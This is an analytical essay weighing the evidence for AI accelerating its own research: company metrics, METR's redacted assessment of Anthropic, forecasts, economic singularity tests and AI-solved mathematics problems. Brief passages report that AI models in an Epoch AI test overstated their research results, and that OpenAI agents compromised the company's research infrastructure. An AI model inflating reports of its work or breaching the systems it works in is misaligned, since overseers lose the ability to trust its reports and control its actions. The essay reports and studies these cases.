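Each side had an explanation for the other's views. People who believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, which have investors to impress. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one interviewee said that anyone raising such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics have less money at stake, but they face pressure too. The sample is also weak, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and ten came through personal contacts.

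*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. This suggests widespread worry, though a researcher could want a slowdown without believing that an explosion is close.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, most of whom have no stake in an AI company's share price. In the April and May 2026 survey, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, expected it in 2050. That is far later than the executives' dates, but the panel uses a demanding definition of AGI and has repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In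 late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 33 percent on a test of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants a pause in frontier AI development, has instead moved its forecast much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had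 moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026 or 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that can replace the best human ones | 2027 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than 90 percent of professionals in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
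| Panel experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project has no shares to sell, but its new date still relies on information from the companies. Its biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing, which METR based on Anthropic's internal data. One of the project's other methods extends a graph that Anthropic published, and another extends workers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Anthropic's filing, METR's estimate and the new forecast therefore all depend heavily on evidence from one company, and an error in its records could distort all three.

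*AI 2027*, the project's 2025 scenario, also tied its authors' public reputation to a 2027 date. But they had already moved their dates later when the evidence seemed to require it, and they admit that they don't know why their model failed to predict the recent speed-up.

Some people also belong to both camps. Chan and colleagues include OpenAI's chief scientist and an economist who works for both Anthropic and the University of Virginia, alongside academics with no such ties. The company connections make the paper better informed, but they also mean it can't count as an outside check on the companies.

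### Forecasts that become targets

Executives can help to make their own forecasts come true. Sociologists who study expectations in technology, such as Harro van Lente, describe how a promise turns into a requirement. Once enough people expect an advance, companies and funders plan around it, and anyone who doesn't keep up looks like a failure.

Moore's law is the standard example. Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast began as an extrapolation from a few years of data. Chip makers can't shrink their transistors until their suppliers have spent years developing better machines, and suppliers won't fund that work unless they know what chip makers will want. The doubling rate gave everyone a common timetable. From the 1990s, the industry published shared roadmaps listing what each new generation of chips would need, including problems nobody yet knew how to solve. Each company assumed its rivals would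 meet the schedule, so it spent what it needed to keep up. This helps explain why the industry kept the trend going even as each doubling took far more research.

Belief in self-improving AI could work the same way. If Anthropic thinks it will lose to rivals that automate their research, it has to try to automate its own, and its rivals can follow the same reasoning. Their forecasts then attract the money, chips and staff that make automation more likely. The leaders' statements are therefore partly plans, which are informative but a poor substitute for checking whether AI is actually improving itself.

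Expectations can't remove technical limits. The chip industry's timetable could not stop transistors from approaching the size of atoms, and confidence won't raise the returns to AI research if each improvement is too hard to find. Believing a forecast can also make it less likely to come true. Lifland and colleagues published their 2027 date partly to persuade people to pause AI development, and if governments took the date seriously enough to impose a pause, it would probably turn out to be wrong.

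## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. A month earlier, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. None of these figures shows a speed-up that keeps growing, which an intelligence explosion requires.

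### How much of the work Claude does

The most quoted figure is the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put it at 80 percent for June 2026. By September it was over 90 percent, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). According to the filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

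Neither number measures how much work AI saves. Suppose engineers typed as much code as in 2024 and Claude added 44 lines for each line they typed. Claude's share would be about 98 percent, but the engineers would have saved no typing. The extra code might be very useful or might be tests that nobody needed, and a line count wouldn't show which.

Anthropic's other measure is closer to research itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic released in September, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, 378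 at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then graded the tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

"Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from general instructions and people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the measured work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

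Claude was grading Claude, which is an obvious weakness because a second copy may share the first one's blind spots. The jump from 1 to 26 percent in six months may also exaggerate the change. If Claude was already close to leading many of the tasks, a modest improvement could have moved a lot of them from "collaborates" to "leads" at once. And the quarter of the work that Claude leads may not include the most important decisions.

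Anthropic took difficult points in real research sessions and compared the next step Claude proposed with the one a researcher chose. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. That is progress in judgment rather than in writing code, though choosing the next step within a project is easier than choosing the project.

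### Why 90 percent of the code does not mean ten times the research

Research doesn't go ten times as fast when AI writes 90 percent of the code, because checking the code, planning and analysis still take time. The table below illustrates this with an invented project that used to take 20 working days. In the middle column, AI writes 90 percent of the code and a researcher spends a day checking it. In the last column, AI also halves the time needed for planning and analysis.

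| Step | Days without AI | AI writes 90% of the code | AI also helps plan and analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and designing the experiment | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Writing code by hand | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Checking AI's code | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Waiting for the training run | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Analysing results and deciding what to do next | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Speed compared with before | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

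Automating nearly all the coding makes this project less than one and a half times as fast. The share of time spent waiting for the training run rises from a quarter at first to almost half in the last column. Even if AI reduced every other step to nothing, the run would still take five days, so the project could go at most four times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require shortening the run through more chips, smaller experiments or more efficient training.

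The example slightly understates AI's effect, because a researcher can start another project while the first one runs. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI's help, they now try far more of them. Output can therefore rise by more than the speed of any single project. But the extra experiments have to share the same chips, and researchers have probably already tried the ideas they thought most promising.

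### METR's estimate for Anthropic

A better approach is to measure how quickly the models improve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and records of AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

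The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Brinsa, METR plotted unreleased models by the date when most Anthropic employees could use them. The date of internal access matters because a model can help build its successor long before it is released to the public, if it is released at all.

Scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. That amounts to nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The result is sensitive to how METR does the calculation:

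| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes partly from different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR also warned that models now get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

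Most of the team concluded from the index and other evidence that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that it applied to well-specified tasks. Such tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, both of which open-ended research often lacks.

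METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train the models. It thought that factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

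The 80 percent figure implies that AI contributes somewhat less than the headline speedup. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. If the pace has risen only to 1.4, as in the analysis with all developers, AI multiplies it by about 1.3.

### What Anthropic withheld

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the assessment harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies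 how to go faster.

METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed where redactions affected them, so the assessment deserves more trust than a company's own announcement. However, Anthropic dropped one planned check, of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

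The redacted material could support or weaken the case for acceleration. METR wrote that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the private case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That is a natural reading, but only someone who has seen the evidence can confirm it.

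The public version of an earlier document, Anthropic's August risk report, described a significant speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a figure of 1.97. The public wording was accurate if that figure was right, but it gave readers the wrong impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

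### Other explanations for the doubling

In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that even if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, the cause may be an ordinary advance in training that any company could make once. The most capable models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. Epoch AI dates that acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in steps before answering. Nostalgebraist points out that only OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so by a similar amount in late 2025.

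Nobody credits AI agents with the 2024 acceleration, because agents were too weak then. Anthropic may have learned to train reasoning models on a large scale a year after OpenAI did. If so, each company has sped up once, rather than the whole frontier speeding up twice and reaching four times its original rate. This might also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer, since the earlier period then contains OpenAI's faster progress.

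METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI were important in late 2025. Anthropic has also said that the gains it could identify behind Claude Mythos, a model that scored far above its predecessors, came from human research without significant help from AI. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has kept the pace high since then. METR could not publish its reasons for crediting AI, so nostalgebraist's explanation remains a serious alternative.

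Unreleased models continued to improve quickly after Mythos, which rules out a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see that pattern. But dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. If so, the lasting acceleration is smaller than 1.9, and part of the past year's gain will not recur.

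### OpenAI's agents, by length and type of task

OpenAI has measured individual tasks in more detail. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

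By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that its research staff worked. Before June, they had run for less time than the staff worked. This figure measures only running time, so it would rise even if the agents made no progress in the extra hours. Experiments per active researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI had far more computing power than in 2025, so it cannot credit the whole increase to agents.

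A second report with the same main title followed on 18 November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate also depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

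Longer tasks need more supervision. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A success rate that counts those tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much agents could do alone.

Gains on single tasks can produce much larger gains on whole projects. If a project consists of three tasks in a row and an agent has to complete each one unaided, it would succeed about 1 percent of the time at March's rate (0.23³) and about 10 percent at October's (0.46³). Doubling the success rate on each task therefore raises the success rate on the project eightfold. Real tasks aren't statistically independent, as this calculation assumes, but it suggests how steady progress could make agents seem suddenly much more autonomous. It also shows that they are still far from running a long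 project reliably.

OpenAI's method has weaknesses too. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. The success rate overstates what agents can do if researchers keep most of the difficult problems for themselves, and it understates how fast agents are improving if researchers delegate harder work each month.

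OpenAI also classified the agents' output and found that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of it in August. People decided which ideas to pursue and when to scale up, pause or release a system. The September report warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because the hardest steps to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power may become a tighter limit.

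Safeguards can slow research as well. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI shut down the service that its training depended on and brought it back with heavy restrictions. Reinforcement learning training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, and faster coding did not help much with the delay.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). An internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment.

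In an interview published by The News International, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 29 November 2026).

The two accounts are partly compatible. Kavukcuoglu used the term to mean AI that helps build its successors, which does not imply that people are no longer involved or that progress is accelerating. AI could also help Google release models more often without making capabilities rise any faster, if each release brings a smaller improvement. Models released after the October report may also have benefited more from AI than earlier ones.

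The accounts conflict if the "recent gains" include Argon, because the October report gave other reasons for Argon's score. In that case, the October report is the better evidence. It included a measured trend and an explanation for the one result that departed from it, while the interview included no comparable measurement. Kavukcuoglu also had a reason to sound as advanced as his rivals, who had spent the autumn publishing figures about AI-led research.

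Google's result is also a reason not to generalise from Anthropic. Both companies use AI to write most of their code, but only Anthropic shows clear signs of faster progress. Anthropic may use its agents better, or its acceleration may have another cause.

### Tests of independent research

The companies' figures mostly describe AI working alongside people. To test whether AI can do the inventive part of research alone, researchers have to give it an open problem and judge the results.

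In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

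The test was hard because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have found anything as good. The result therefore shows that the models fell far short of a successful human discovery, but it doesn't show that they were worse than an ordinary researcher. The exaggerated write-ups may be more worrying. A company that let AI run its research would depend on honest reports of which ideas worked, and errors could build up quickly if each experiment started from the inflated results of the last.

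In *Can AI conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished, so the agents could not have learned them in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a tiny sample, and authors may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly, though they also know best what a good answer would need.

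Both tests are consistent with the companies' own data, in which agents are much better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing or whether it has worked. METR similarly found that AI inside Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon.

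### One doubling or a speed-up that keeps growing

METR has a single year of data since the acceleration began, which is too little to distinguish between several very different futures. Suppose a company used to make one year's worth of progress per year. The table shows its total progress if it jumps ahead once and then returns to its old pace, if its pace doubles once and stays there, or if its pace doubles every year.

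| Years since the change | One-off jump | One lasting doubling | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 30 |

All three columns show two years of progress after one year. Newer internal models are evidence against the first column, at least in its pure form. Distinguishing between the other two requires at least another year of data or a detailed look at how progress changed from month to month.

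Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the first year already shows more than this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) argues in three steps that AI must be speeding up researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two to double the progress of the models.

The first concerns training compute, which also makes models better and has kept growing at about its old rate. If better algorithms used to provide half of all progress, they now have to arrive three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

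Her second step accounts for the computing power researchers need to test their algorithms. If labour and computing matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour has to increase by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times. Finally, she raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She means that it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside, not that each has become a team of ten.

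In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is similar to Cotra's figure but adds little support for it. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had concluded that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people find it hard to judge their own productivity accurately. METR also treated the emoji polls as very loose evidence.

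Cotra's number also depends heavily on computing's share of research effort. If that share is two-thirds, which is about what Ho and Whitfill guess, labour has to rise by the cube of the improvement instead of the square. The range becomes 8 to 27 times, before any allowance for new ideas getting harder to find. Her main point still holds, because every version of the calculation gives a figure well above two.

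If new ideas keep getting harder to find, as she argues, AI must give researchers more and more help just to hold progress at twice the old pace. In the table, a lasting doubling in the pace of model progress would therefore hide a growing speed-up in labour. That would be a real feedback loop, but it would only offset the growing difficulty of research, not produce an explosion.

Cotra thinks that progress could instead compound very quickly, and that simply extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year. Extrapolating similarly, Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is worth taking seriously, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Not seeing an obstacle is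 also much weaker evidence than observing a second doubling would be.

### How much of an explosion is visible

The public evidence gives a different answer for each of the three conditions that an intelligence explosion has to meet.

| Condition | Status in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI does a large share of AI research | Met for coding, not for research as a whole | Claude writes over 90 percent of Anthropic's code but leads about a quarter of its research and development |
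| AI progress is faster as a result | Probably met at Anthropic, not shown for the industry | METR's estimate of a doubling, against Google's steady trend |
| The speed-up keeps growing without more people or chips | Cannot be judged from public data | One year of results, with much of the relevant evidence redacted |

The first condition could be met fairly soon. If the share of work that Claude leads kept rising as it did between February and August, it would pass half within another year. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends Anthropic's data and finds near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Both extrapolations assume that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first quarter of tasks, which is doubtful because they include planning and judgement.

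Anthropic has been more cautious than METR about the second condition. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In the amended version of 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected rather than on what it had observed.

Testing the third condition requires measuring AI's effect on research repeatedly, while either holding staff and computing power fixed or correcting for their growth. No company has published such a comparison. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress, which would be a good start, but could not release them. The capability index offers a cruder test. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's models have gained about 29 points a year since October 2025. Another 29 points by October 2027 would suggest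 that the pace had doubled once and stayed at that level. A gain closer to 58 would mean that the pace had doubled again, and researchers would then have to work out how much of the increase came from new chips and staff.

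## Signs of acceleration outside the AI companies

Kurzweil's thesis covers technology as a whole, so if he is right, acceleration should eventually appear outside AI companies, for instance in output per hour of work. So far it barely has. US productivity is growing at close to its average rate since 1947, and AI has raised output mainly through spending on data centres and the accompanying stock market boom, rather than by making workers more productive. Mathematics is the main exception. By one count, more of its best-known open problems were solved in six months of 2026 than in the previous 34 years.

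### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, worked out what a singularity would look like in economic data. His 2021 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, dates it to the point where the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year. At that rate output doubles in under four years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent growth.

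Better computers don't guarantee such growth, because people still need physical goods such as food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. Growth depends on how readily businesses replace labour with "information capital", meaning computers and software, as it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour. If businesses then use over 10 percent more computing per worker, the elasticity is above 1 and computing's share of their spending grows. If they use less than 10 percent more, the elasticity is below 1 and the share shrinks.

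Nordhaus put this into a standard growth equation:

growth of output = α × (growth of capital + growth in its quality) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is capital's share of income. With an elasticity above 1, α rises towards 1, and the slow growth of the labour force no longer limits economic growth. Computers then produce the output that pays for more and better computers. Nordhaus tried an elasticity of 1.25 with capital that improves by 10 percent a year, and growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. Eventually the growth rate rises exponentially, which is the double exponential in Kurzweil's appendix, so output stays finite on every date. With an elasticity below 1, α falls towards zero, and even spectacular progress in computing eventually makes no difference to growth.

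He drew six tests from the model and applied them to US data up to about 2015.

| Test | What it would show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Machines can take over from labour | Ambiguous, close to 1 |
| Faster productivity growth | The same inputs produce more and more | Failed; growth had slowed since the 1970s |
| Rising share of income for capital | Machines do more of the work | Passed, but a century from the threshold |
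| More capital per unit of output, adjusted for quality | Computing power piles up | Failed; the ratio was falling slowly |
| Rising share of information capital | Computers and software displace other equipment | Passed, but over a century from the threshold |
| Large gains that official statistics miss | Acceleration is real but hidden | Failed; the gains were too small |

The last test addresses Kurzweil's objection to Norvig that economic statistics miss improvements in quality. Nordhaus's 2015 working paper of the same title valued the time Americans spend on the Internet for personal purposes at about $135 billion a year, or 0.7 percent of GDP. If all of that value had appeared since 1995, official figures would have understated growth by only 0.04 percentage points a year.

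The dates for the two positive results deserve little confidence. Nordhaus extended straight lines, but in his own model very little happens for decades and then growth shoots up. A reader in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that he used a fairly small amount of short-term data and strong assumptions about how technology changes an economy. The failed tests are better evidence, and they make it very unlikely that an economic singularity was under way in 2015, though that was years before ChatGPT.

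### The main tests with 2026 figures

The latest US figures appear to support the claim of acceleration. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020.

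Quarterly figures vary widely, though. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts growth of 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4 percent, slightly more than the 2.1 percent in the bureau's first estimate, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

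Corporations outside finance did much better, gaining 5.0 percent over the year. Several such years in a row would be remarkable, but a single good year can have many causes, and these corporations' profits per unit of output also rose by 18.7 percent. Output per hour in manufacturing fell slightly.

The long-run average of 2.2 percent is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's claim that the general rate of innovation doubles every ten years. If output per hour kept up with innovation, its gains would also double every decade, which requires growth of about 7 percent a year. At 2.2 percent, the yearly gains take 32 years to double. A constant delay in businesses' use of new inventions wouldn't explain the difference, because it would shift the curve to later dates without flattening it.

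Labour's share of income has fallen, as Nordhaus's model predicts. In the third quarter, workers received 52.7 percent of the value of nonfarm business output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47.3 percent is roughly capital's share as Nordhaus measured it. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share passes 80 percent. At the pace he found after 2000, 0.47 percentage points a year, reaching 80 percent would take about another 70 years. Labour's share began falling well before anyone used a language model, so a record low is not by itself a sign of AI.

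The Stanford Digital Economy Lab keeps a larger set of tests up to date in *Tracking the economic singularity*. It compares 12 indicators with the range expected from their behaviour up to 2019. In July 2026 it found strong evidence of a transformation in two, mild evidence in four and nothing unusual in six, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth. It concluded that there was "no decisive evidence".

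The two strong results are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both continue old trends. The lab counts these trends as evidence because it compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so any indicator that has kept rising since then scores well.

Interest rates may be more informative. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they demand more interest. The lab's tracker listed interest rates as neutral in an earlier version and as mild evidence of acceleration by July. But rates also rise when companies compete for money to build data centres, whether or not the investment pays off.

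### Building data centres and using them

AI can raise output in two ways. Building a data centre adds to GDP through payments to builders and suppliers, even if nobody ever uses it. AI can also help workers get more done, which increases what the economy is able to produce. An economic singularity requires this second kind of gain to keep growing.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, estimated the first kind with the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. He found that spending on data centres and their equipment had risen by 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output. By the third quarter of 2026 the buildout had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom that came with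 it. These figures are totals since mid-2024, not annual additions to growth.

Furman believes that AI has also begun to raise productivity a little, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". Economists at the Federal Reserve are more doubtful. They find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). The Washington think tank CSIS compares the pickup with the recovery from the 2009 crisis, when employers cut hours faster than output fell. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output grew by about 5 percent a year (*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*). The past year was somewhat better than the comparison with 2009 suggests, since hours rose slightly and output grew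 by 2.6 percent, but that is about half the growth rate of the late 1990s.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic and thinks a productivity liftoff has begun (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Under his "J-curve" theory, businesses that adopt a major technology first spend time and money reorganising their work, which lowers measured productivity, and collect the gains later. The theory fits the history of earlier technologies fairly well. But five months after he announced the liftoff, the tracker from the Stanford lab he directs showed no break in productivity growth.

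The AI buildout could be historic without any of this changing. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that it will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6 percent of US GDP a year. That is a larger share than canals, railways or electrification took. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter) calculates that the biggest technology firms' spending makes sense if they see a real chance of a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This estimate reflects what the companies hope for, and they may be wrong.

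### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Mathematics shows clear acceleration. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them and checked which of the top 100 had been solved. Thirty-two were solved in the six months before early December 2026, during a wave of results by AI systems and by people who relied heavily on them. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four, so the recent pace is 16 times the record.

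Ranking by mentions stops the author from picking problems that suit the argument, which was the main weakness of Kurzweil's milestones. But mathematicians may mention a problem because it is easy to state, not because it is deep or difficult. The list also has only 100 problems, and at the recent pace the ones still open would be solved within about a year, though they are probably harder. The count is therefore very good evidence of a sudden jump, but we can't use it to tell whether the pace is still increasing.

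djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which sometimes takes no more than a long search. In the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of the results people had produced over the previous decade. OpenAI's release of October 2026 had a similar mix. Its model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, and 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*. They put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000, less than a mathematician's salary for a week.

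The most famous of the solved problems is the Riemann hypothesis. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula for roughly how many there are below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a statement about a related function that puts a tight limit on how far the true count can differ from the formula. Generations of mathematicians proved theorems that assumed the hypothesis was true, but nobody could prove the hypothesis itself.

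On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with internal versions of Claude. He guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day and reported the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). By 25 November there was a version of 76,000 lines.

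This is a real acceleration in an important field, but it has had no visible effect on the economy. When asked about practical uses for OpenAI's October results, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of none. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) adds that anyone who keeps raising this point misunderstands how mathematics eventually advances science and technology. The historical record supports him, though such advances have often taken decades.

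### Why mathematics moved first

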